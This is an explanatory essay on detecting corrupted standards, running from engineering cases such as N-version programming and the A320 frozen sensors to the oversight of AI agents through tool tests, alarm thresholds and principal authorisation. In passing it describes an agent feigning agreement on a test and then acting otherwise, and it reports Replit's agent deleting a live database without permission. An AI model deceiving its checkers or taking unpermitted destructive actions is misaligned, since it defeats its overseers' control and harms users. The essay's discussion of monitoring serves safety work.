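Programs written at different universities also failed on the same cases, so students sharing mistakes within one university cannot fully explain the overlap. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed on every one of those cases. If their failures had been independent, they would be expected to coincide less than once. The correlation between their failures is about 0.59.

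These counts somewhat overstate how many errors a comparison would miss. Each program produced 241 results per case, and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure, so two programs could fail on the same case with different wrong results. A voter would at least detect that disagreement.

Some of the shared faults came from natural misunderstandings. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact mathematics, but the cosines of 0 and 0.5 degrees differ by only 0.00004, so a program that rounds numbers can treat the angles as equal. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by using the angle at one of them. That angle is 180 degrees if the point is in the middle and 0 if it is at an end, and more than one student forgot one of these cases.

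Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble. Another possibility is that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Testing would then improve each program but make the remaining errors more alike.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment covered one small problem, and they concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than they would be if their errors were independent, not that they are useless. But the result is enough to show that versions written by different people do not always have independent errors.

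Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high, as it is for the most critical systems. To check that two programs fail together no more than once in a billion runs, engineers would need billions of runs.

### Two sensors frozen at nearly the same angle

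An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wings stall and no longer produce enough lift. The Airbus A320 has three sensors that measure this angle, and its computers use the readings to keep the aircraft from stalling.

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T left Perpignan in southern France to check the systems of a leased A320 before it went back to its owner, Air New Zealand. BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes the flight in *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*. In level flight at about 32,000 feet, sensors 1 and 2 got stuck in place for the rest of the flight. The crew later lost control while testing the stall protections, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

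According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the investigation, someone had rinsed the aircraft without shielding the sensors, and water got into at least two of the three and later froze. *Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) gives the frozen readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These were normal for cruising flight, so the crew had no abnormal reading to notice. The readings became badly wrong only when the aircraft slowed and the true angle rose.

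A passage on the pilots' forum PPRuNe (2010) that appears to come from the investigators' final report states that two sensors had blocked at identical values, which disabled the protections. The computers probably rejected the third sensor's reading because it disagreed with the other two. Pen Test Partners' *Airbus AoA angle of attack sensor issue* describes this happening on an Airbus A321, where two sensors stuck and the computers discarded the only valid reading. If the true angle on flight 888T had been 15 degrees, the sensors would have read 4.2, 3.8 and about 15 degrees, and a system that trusts the two closest readings would have rejected the correct one.

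A vote needs 2*t* + 1 sensors to tolerate *t* failures, so three sensors can tolerate one. That is enough if sensors fail one at a time, but one careless rinse could disable two of them.

### Shared errors among language models

People increasingly use one language model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

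This 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the correlation *r* in the formula above. It matters most for voting. If two models out of three make different mistakes, there is no majority and someone may look into it, but if they make the same mistake, their wrong answer wins the vote.

Kim and colleagues found that models with the same developer or design shared more errors, but that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that models used as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the exact figures may have changed. Still, buying the checker from a different company is clearly not enough to show that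 its errors are independent.

### Tests with known answers

Outside checks differ in the faults they can find.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test with known answers | Machinery that gives wrong results on the tested cases | Faults on other cases, and errors in the answers |
| Protected copy of the standard | Changes since someone made the copy | Errors in the original, and changes in anything not copied |
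| Second route to the same quantity | Faults in one route only | Faults that both routes inherit |
| Comparison with other speakers | One speaker's change of meaning | A change that all the speakers share |

Facebook looked for defective processors by running tests with known answers. How well such tests work depends mostly on whether they include a case that the fault affects. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of cases, then *m* randomly chosen tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. When *f* is 5%, 32 tests find it about 81% of the time and 59 tests about 95%. One of the geometry faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment caused only 37 failures in a million cases, so 200 random tests would miss it 99.3% of the time.

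*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to the tools that AI agents call, such as programs that convert units or look up the weather. An agent usually chooses a tool by its description, which an attacker can copy. When an operator first approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 inputs and records the responses. Later it sends some or all of those inputs again and compares the new responses with the recorded ones, ignoring details that should change, such as timestamps. If the difference is too large, it refuses the tool.

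The researchers tested this on an agent carrying out 16 tasks, after replacing some of its tools with altered ones. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of the tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. Wrong responses fell from 93 out of 1,476 calls to 20 out of 1,159, and ProbeID refused another 102 calls. The benchmark's own measure of success stayed at 100% throughout, so anyone relying on it would have thought nothing was wrong.

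All the remaining wrong values came from two tools, and none of the recorded inputs could reveal that these tools' behaviour had been altered. One tool stored tables of numbers, but the tests only queried tables that nobody had created. The other accepted so few kinds of input that only seven different tests were possible. Repeating the tests would not have helped with either tool.

Tests also work better if they are unpredictable. Suppose an attacker's tool behaves correctly on 90% of inputs, including all those in a fixed test set. It will pass that test every time. A secret random selection of 32 inputs from a larger set, on which the tool is also correct 90% of the time, would expose it with probability 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%.

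ProbeID also depends on its own reference standard. If the tool was already compromised when the operator approved it, the recorded answers are the compromised ones, and ProbeID will accept it from then on. ProbeID would probably reject an uncompromised replacement, since its answers would not match the recorded ones. ProbeID also can't detect a tool that gives the right response while secretly sending the user's messages to someone else. Detecting that would require a check on what the tool sends, such as a record of its network traffic.

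### A protected copy of the standard

A resident who has written "20 degrees" on a card can use it to detect a memory fault that changes the thermostat's setting to 25. The copy is useful only if the fault cannot alter it too, so a card in a drawer gives more protection than a second entry in the same failing memory chip.

A copy preserves only what somebody thought to include. Chen and colleagues locked the software version that each of 59 real tools used, then sent the tools the same inputs for eleven weeks. Seven tools still changed their responses. Three were weather tools with updated information, which was harmless. Three others changed after the researchers reinstalled them, although their recorded version numbers stayed the same. The software they relied on allowed a range of versions of another component, and reinstalling brought in a different one. None of these cases showed any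 sign of malice.

The original standard can also be a sample instead of a rule. When developers repeatedly train a language model on text from its own earlier versions, its output can deteriorate. Li and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model. Models that kept 10% of the original human-written data for each round predicted text better than models that kept none, but they also trained for twice as long in each round, which may explain some of the difference. Keeping some of the original text is still a sensible precaution, because it contains information that a model's output may have lost.

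However well protected, a written copy cannot preserve the meaning of its own words, as with the child's note about endive.

### A second route to the same quantity

Flight 888T's crew could have checked the stall protections without relying on the frozen angle sensors. According to the passage on PPRuNe, their document listed theoretical minimum speeds, but nobody called them out before the test. Speed readings come from different instruments, which the ice in the angle sensors would not affect. If the aircraft had slowed below the listed speed and the protection had not acted, the crew would have had a reason to stop.

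When two routes disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong, but sometimes a system can respond safely anyway. Knight and Leveson describe two examples from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors controlled the slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself, and the crew could continue safely with backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed, which delayed trains but stopped them whichever program was wrong.

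Finding out whether two routes are really separate takes some investigation. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project that prepared specifications for the same software in three different languages. One person wrote all three, so that person's misunderstandings could appear in every version. Kodak used two types of null corrector to test its backup Hubble mirror. This was a better check, because a misplaced lens in one would not have put the same error into the other.

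A shared source can be hard to avoid. All 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were written from one specification, and so was the 28th program, which served as the standard. If the specification had described the wrong missile defence system, all 28 might have implemented it perfectly and agreed. The researchers thought serious errors in the specification were unlikely, based on an earlier experiment that had already exposed and corrected its problems rather than on the comparison of the programs.

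### Asking other speakers

Comparing how people apply a word to particular cases can reveal that one of them has started to use it differently, which a stored rule or a second calculation may not. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a procedure for AI agents. In its example, one agent tells another to flag "high-risk" cases. If the first means any case with a possible problem and the second takes it to mean only severe ones, both can believe they are following the same policy.

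The procedure shows both agents the same series of events. For each event, each agent answers "yes", "no" or "undecided" to whether a term applies, and a public log records every answer. The procedure counts the contradictions, where one agent says yes and the other says no, and calculates an upper limit for the true rate of contradiction. It certifies the term if that limit is low enough and both agents gave a definite answer often enough. For important decisions, the agents may use only certified terms.

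With a 5% maximum and the 95% confidence level used in the simulations, a term needs at least 52 comparisons without a contradiction. One contradiction raises the minimum to 87 comparisons. Rare terms can therefore fail simply because there are too few cases to test them on.

The confidence level means that a term whose true contradiction rate is above 5% should pass at most about one time in twenty. This doesn't imply that 95% of certified terms are sound. If the agents disagreed too often about every term, a few terms might still pass by luck, and all of those would be unsound.

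Schoenegger and colleagues tested the procedure in simulations with two agents and six colour words.

| Difference between the agents | Contradictions, all terms | Contradictions, certified terms | Average number of certified terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Large | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The rate in the last row is low mostly because the agents had no terms left to use. In 95 of the 100 runs with large differences, no term passed.

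A certificate can also go out of date. In another simulation, one agent changed its use of a word after certification, and contradictions about certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. The proposed remedy is to retest terms at intervals on fresh events and withdraw the certificate from any that fail. This brought contradictions back to about 2% but reduced the number of usable terms from 4.4 to 3.5.

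The agents can restore a lost term by agreeing on one meaning and passing the test again. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest adopting the meaning of whichever agent has given more definite answers in the past. This is a convenient way to reach agreement, but the agent with more definite answers may be the one whose meaning drifted.

They also tried the procedure on two small language models that they had trained to moderate online content differently. Only the terms "benign" and "sensitive" passed, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed, though a moderator could hardly work without them. Contradictions fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, but the final test used 50 events, so this is only a first indication.

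Two agents can still disagree about combinations of certified words. They might agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". The procedure also assumes that agents answer honestly. An agent that could recognise the test might pretend to agree and use the word differently afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues thought this was probably beyond current systems, but they recommend unpredictable test times and hidden test cases as systems improve.

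The procedure counts only contradictions between the two agents, so it would miss a drift in meaning that they shared. If one software update led both to treat "high-risk" as meaning only severe cases, they would agree on every fresh event and the term would stay certified. Someone could detect the change by presenting some old events from the public log again and comparing the new answers with the recorded ones. The comparison would not show whether the old meaning or the new one was right.

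### How far apart to put the checks

An outside check takes time and money, so most systems can't have one after every step. Li and colleagues give a rule for the longest gap between checks. The rule divides a task into steps, such as one round in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. Let *p* now stand for the lowest probability that a step is correct, given that all the steps since the last check were correct. The probability that all *L* steps in a run after a check are correct is then at least *p* to the power *L*.

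If the designer wants this guarantee to be no lower than a target *τ*, the longest allowed gap is

*L*\* = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, the answer is 13. Thirteen steps are all correct at least 51.3% of the time, but for fourteen the guarantee is only 48.8%. The result changes quickly with the inputs. Raising *p* to 0.99 allows 68 steps, while keeping *p* at 0.95 and asking for *τ* = 0.9 allows only 2.

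The steps do not have to be independent. The rule still holds for an agent that gets worse after a mistake, because *p* only describes steps that follow correct ones. But *p* has to hold at every point, including late in a long task, and the designer has to measure it against a sound standard. The work must also be correct at the start of each stretch.

A target of 0.5 applies before the outside check corrects anything, so the finished work can be much more reliable than that. Li and colleagues consider a task of 100 steps with eight checks, one after every 13 steps and one at the end. If each check leaves correct work alone and repairs incorrect work with probability *q* = 0.99, the chance that the work is correct after all eight checks is at least 96.2%.

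This result depends heavily on *q*, which shared errors lower. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, the second checker caught only 38% of the first one's errors. With *q* = 0.38, the same eight checks guarantee only a 5.7% chance that the work is correct after every check. The true chance could be higher, since an agent may fix some mistakes itself, but the designer could no longer count on a higher chance.

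The rule also doesn't account for how much damage a single step can do. Li and colleagues therefore call for a check before any irreversible action, wherever it falls in the schedule. They cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database without permission while nobody was supposed to change the code. A check a few steps later would have found the mistake only after the data was gone.

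## Judging the outside check, and telling corruption from justified change

A check before an irreversible action helps only if somebody can judge its result. The check has its own standard, which may be wrong, and the agent has to interpret the result. Perkin-Elmer's engineers had two instruments that showed the error in the Hubble mirror, but they blamed the instruments. Even a sound check may show only that a standard has changed, and standards sometimes change for good reasons.

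### Checks that need checking

Suppose a thermostat shows 20 degrees and a second thermometer shows 22. The resident could send the thermometer to a laboratory to be compared with a better one. She could then ask how the laboratory knows that its thermometer is right, and ask the same about whatever that one was checked against. Philosophers call this a regress, and nobody can complete it because the series of checks is endless.

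One answer is to stop checking at something people trust by default. The philosophers Thomas Reid and G. E. Moore pointed out that anyone who investigates has to assume something, so it makes sense to assume what nobody seriously doubts, such as that people normally have two eyes. Ayer's objection about private language suggests that a stopping point like this is unavoidable, since every check ends with someone recognizing something. But people who are dreaming or drugged can find falsehoods just as obvious.

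Another answer is to rely on agreement among many sources. Besides the thermometer, the resident may have a high heating bill and a visitor who complains of the heat. All three are unlikely to be misleading in the same direction by coincidence, so she can trust them together without first proving any one of them reliable. This fails if the sources share a cause of error, as BIPM's worn cylinders did, and their agreement can't show whether they share one.

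The resident can also stop checking for practical reasons and stay willing to start again. Karl Popper thought that people should criticise their beliefs rather than try to justify them, and act on those that have best survived criticism. In that spirit, the resident could adjust the thermostat now, without having proved that the second thermometer is right, and reconsider if another thermometer gives a different reading.

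Logicians have studied an exact version of the regress. A consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but mathematicians can add the claim that it is consistent as a new axiom. The stronger system can't prove its own consistency either, so they can repeat the step. Li and colleagues recount how Alan Turing studied such sequences, which can continue even beyond an infinite series of steps. If the steps are well chosen, every true statement that all natural numbers have some computer-checkable property becomes provable at some point. Adding an axiom is mechanical, but no mechanical test can always tell which ways of continuing the sequence are valid, so someone still has to make a judgement that the rules don't supply.

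### Rules about when to doubt

An agent also needs a rule for weighing a check against its own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a witness who has identified a suspect and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. She saw the person close up, so it is not obvious how much weight she should give the general finding against what she saw.

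Any rule for settling such conflicts can also be doubted. Suppose Sam lowers his confidence in a belief whenever he gets good evidence that his judgement about it is unreliable. He then learns that many well-informed people reject this rule. According to the rule, he should now doubt the rule itself. But if he stops following it, he loses his reason for doubting it and should start following it again, which brings the doubt back.

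Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued in 2014 that adding more rules does not help. Someone can have reason to doubt a rule with exceptions, and also a higher rule for choosing among the lower ones. Either the rules go on forever or there is one that no evidence can overturn. If some rule has to be immune from doubt, it might as well be the ordinary one of believing what the evidence supports. She concludes that evidence of one's own impairment should not change the original belief at all.

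Adam Elga instead exempts the rule about doubt, drawing on an argument that a person's most basic methods have to recommend themselves. Readers couldn't follow a manual with instructions to follow a different manual wherever the two disagreed. Christensen thinks Sam can escape the loop without an exemption by continuing to follow the rule while doubting it, but this would leave Sam with beliefs he suspects are irrational. Neither reply shows which rule deserves this treatment, since Yudkowsky's creatures, who expect every pattern to break, could exempt their rule too.

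If people had to revise every belief that they had no independent reason to trust, they would soon have little left to reason with. Katia Vavova and Christensen argue that a weaker requirement avoids this scepticism. Under it, people should revise a belief if they have good independent reason to think it mistaken. They would then trust their beliefs by default until they had such a reason.

Schoenfield (2022) doubts that anyone can justify drawing the line in any particular place. She argues that reasoning aimed at truth can't settle whether to give in to a doubt on a given occasion. If she is right, the decision to stop is at least partly practical. Joshua Schechter similarly suggests that ordinary people may be allowed to stop once they have done what they can.

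### One self-check and two alarms

Once an agent accepts some checks provisionally, it can calculate how much weight to give them. Suppose that 2% of agents of a certain kind have corrupted standards. A self-check passes 99% of the sound agents and 95% of the corrupted ones. An outside check raises an alarm for 5% of the sound agents and 90% of the corrupted ones. The table starts with 10,000 agents and, at each stage, keeps only those with the stated result.

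| Result so far | Sound agents | Corrupted agents | Probability of corruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks yet | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| Passed the self-check | 9,702 | 190 | 1.9% |
| Then set off one outside alarm | 485 | 171 | 26% |
| Then set off a second, independent alarm | 24 | 154 | 86% |

Passing the self-check hardly changes the probability that an agent is corrupted, because nearly all the corrupted agents pass too. Failing it changes the probability more, raising it to about 9%, because about 98 sound agents and 10 corrupted ones fail.

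An outside alarm is 18 times as likely for a corrupted agent as for a sound one, but sound agents are so much more common that an agent that sets off one alarm has only a 26% chance of being corrupted. Pausing it is still worthwhile if the pause would do less than about a quarter of the harm that a corrupted agent would do in that time. If a second check then raised no alarm, the probability of corruption would fall to 3.6%.

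The 86% figure assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If a shared fault makes half of the first check's false alarms recur in the second, while the second still detects 90% of the corrupted agents that the first flagged, an agent flagged by both has only a 39% probability of being corrupted. If the second check just repeats the first one's verdict, the probability stays at 26%.

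The check's error rates have to be estimated by trying it on agents already judged sound or corrupted from other evidence, and that evidence could be wrong. However, the calculation shows how much a mistake there would matter. If the check gives false alarms for 10% of sound agents, one alarm means a 15% chance of corruption, and two mean 61% rather than 86%. Someone who would stop the agent at either 61% or 86% doesn't need to find out which figure is right.

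### When the agent's own arithmetic is suspect

A corrupted agent may get this calculation wrong. If the same fault lowered its starting estimate of the probability of corruption from 2% to 0.01%, the agent could do the rest of the arithmetic correctly and still conclude, after two alarms, that the probability was only 3%.

The agent could also use its suspect judgement to dismiss the alarm. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, describes a pilot who calculates that he has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns him that he may be short of oxygen and that pilots who do such calculations at his altitude are right only half the time. A "cocky" pilot might cite the calculation as proof that he got it right this time, as some of the drugged volunteers did with their puzzle answers. To rule this out, philosophers usually require him to estimate his reliability without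 using that calculation.

Even with that restriction, it is not clear what he should be confident in. Suppose pilots in his condition are right 60% of the time, and he has concluded that he has enough fuel when the evidence shows he doesn't. One rule tells him to be 60% confident in his own answer, while another tells him to be 60% confident in the answer the evidence supports. An impaired pilot can't knowingly follow the second rule, because he doesn't know what the evidence supports. He can follow the first, which can limit his overconfidence but won't correct his answer. Schoenfield objects that the first rule makes rational belief too easy. In a wide range of cases, it would count any belief as rational, however badly reasoned, as long as the person's confidence matched their expected reliability.

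Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, distinguishes how good a plan is when carried out perfectly from how good it is to adopt. Someone who needs to leave home at 10:30 but always runs half an hour late should plan to leave at 10. In her version of the pilot's case, the evidence makes one answer 99% likely. We can compare two plans with the penalty used for the drugged volunteers, the square of the gap between confidence and truth.

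| Plan | Average penalty if carried out perfectly | Average penalty if half the pilots misread the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be 99% confident in what the evidence supports | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Be 50% confident | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The confident plan is much better for a pilot who will carry it out correctly, but the cautious plan is better for one who may not. Sophie Horowitz objects that, by this reasoning, eating a sandwich before thinking might also count as a good plan for what to believe. Her objection is a problem for a theory of rational belief, but not for a pilot, for whom putting on an oxygen mask before recalculating is an excellent plan.

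The agents in the first table could likewise commit to a stopping rule before anything goes wrong. Among the agents that pass the self-check, stopping after one alarm would halt 171 corrupted agents and 485 sound ones. Stopping after two alarms would halt 154 corrupted agents but only 24 sound ones. Whoever chooses the rule can weigh these outcomes without hurry, and the agent then only has to count alarms.

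A corrupted agent might still miscount, forget the rule or decide that it doesn't apply, so it is safer to have a simple mechanism or another person do the stopping. Li and colleagues cite the Off-Switch Game, a model in which a robot is uncertain whether an action serves a person's goal. If the person judges correctly, the robot does better by letting them switch it off. But people don't always judge correctly. The same paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two did better alone. So anyone who puts a person in charge of the switch should measure how well that person judges when to use it.

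Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. He expected the song to cloud his judgement for a short time, so the crew had good reason to ignore any orders he gave while he could hear it. It is harder to decide whether to follow someone's new orders when they have changed their mind permanently and nothing has obviously clouded their judgement.

### The Russian who asks to be held to his ideals

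Derek Parfit discusses such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as a "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

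The wife has the outside check that a faulty thermostat lacks, because she remembers the original standard and can see that the present one differs. But from this she can tell only that he has changed. The table compares his case with three others, using four possible criteria for a justified change.

| Change | Right by the old standard? | Right by the new one? | Good process? | Authorised? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
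| A memory fault changes a thermostat from 20 to 25 degrees | No | Yes | No | No |
| The resident changes it from 20 to 25 degrees | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A man loses a prejudice after getting to know the people he disliked | No | Yes | Yes | Only by his later self |
| The Russian loses his ideals | No | Yes | Disputed | Only by his later self |

The answers in the second and third columns are the same for every change, so comparing the old and new standards can't separate the good changes from the bad ones.

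### Approval by the earlier or the later self

The young Russian wants his earlier self to decide. Parfit finds this plea understandable and explains how the Russian's wife might feel bound by it. She may think that the young man she married no longer exists, and that she made her promise to him. In that case, her middle-aged husband could not release her from it, just as he could not release her from a promise to a dead friend.

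If the earlier self always decided, people could never correct the values they started with. A young man with a prejudice could make his wife promise to hold him to it, and she would have the same reason to keep her word as the wife of the Russian in Parfit's example. It is also unclear which earlier self should count, since the Russian may have had different ideals at fifteen. Parfit admits there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins.

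Some changes in what a person wants do not imply that either the earlier or the later self was wrong. When Parfit was young, he most wanted to be a poet. He later lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. His younger self might have been disappointed, but it is hard to believe that this gave the older Parfit a strong reason to go on writing poems.

According to Parfit, most people think that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to them, so the later self decides. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat.

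However, if the later self decides, a change that someone had produced with a drug would also pass, as long as the drug left the person content with his new values. His approval is no more informative than Roxanne's hundred agreements with her fuel gauge, because he would approve whether the change was good or bad.

Parfit argues that a rational person must give priority to the values they accept now. If the young Russian expected to change his mind for good reasons, and already knew what they were, he should change it immediately. Giving priority to present values supports both the young man when he signs the document and the older man when he tries to revoke it, so it can't settle the dispute between them. Parfit also considers the sceptical thought that it is arrogant to assume one's present values are the best. He takes this thought seriously, but thinks it may be absurd to tell people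 not to value more what they value more.

### How the change came about

The wife could instead ask whether her husband changed his mind in a good way. Parfit also mentions that she might take the change as a sign that he can no longer make well-considered judgements. People already use this criterion when a friend asks them to refuse him cigarettes and later wants one. They refuse because they think that addiction clouds judgement.

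The wife has some reason to be suspicious, because her husband gave up the idea of giving away land once he had some to lose. Suppose 60 of 100 young socialists who inherit an estate abandon their ideals, compared with 20 of 100 similar socialists who inherit nothing. The inheritance would then account for roughly 40 of the 60 changes. Wealth would tend to produce this change of mind whether or not the ideals were mistaken, so the change would be poor evidence against them.

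This doesn't show that the ideals were right. They had causes too, and he may have adopted them to impress his friends. It also doesn't show whether he is one of the 40, or one of the 20 who would have changed anyway. A bad process can also have a good result, as when a brain injury makes a man forget an old grudge.

Judging the process also requires a standard. The older man may say that running an estate has taught him things about farming that he didn't know at twenty-five, and the younger man would call this an excuse. Their disagreement about what counts as learning may be part of the change the wife is trying to assess, which brings back the regress. She can make some progress by checking specific facts, such as whether farms that other landowners gave away have failed, but those facts won't settle how much he owes the peasants.

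### Who may change the standard

When a standard belongs to somebody else, it is often simpler to check whether they approved the change. Li and colleagues argue that an AI system's goal may change only if its "principal", the person or institution authorised to set the goal, approves. They distinguish revising a goal from clarifying it. An assistant that asks what its user meant by "high-risk" is gathering information to clarify the goal, but one that decides to ignore high-risk cases is revising it and needs permission. The principal's authority comes from rules that an institution has adopted, so being good at analysing goals does not give a system the right to change them.

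This criterion correctly separates the two thermostats, which contain the same number. It also handles a case that Li and colleagues take from a 2024 Canadian tribunal decision. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline's rules did not allow this, and nobody with authority had changed them. The airline argued that the chatbot itself was responsible, but the tribunal rejected this. A company may therefore have to answer for a standard its system states, even if the company never approved it.

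Authorisation can fail if the person who signs lacks the time, evidence or power to refuse. The record of a decision can also be false, so a system needs some way to confirm that an instruction came from its principal. But a system that is too suspicious will reject legitimate changes. For example, a thermostat that treated every new setting as a memory fault would keep returning to 20 degrees after the resident chose 25. Li and colleagues list as an open question whether an authorised revision still takes effect once a system is running.

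A more basic limit is that someone entitled to change a standard can make it worse. If a government lawfully ordered a system to treat some citizens unfairly, the system would not be corrupted in this report's sense, because the change was authorised. Li and colleagues accept that their framework can't determine whether the principal's standard is legitimate, and leave that judgement to society.

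Authorisation helps least when people revise their own values because, like the Russian, they have nobody above them to ask. His document divides the authority between him and his wife, so that neither can revoke it alone. This protects the gift of land from a change in his values, but also lets his wife block a change he made for good reasons. The protection is weaker if she has grown used to the same comforts, because her judgement may then have changed for the same reason as his.
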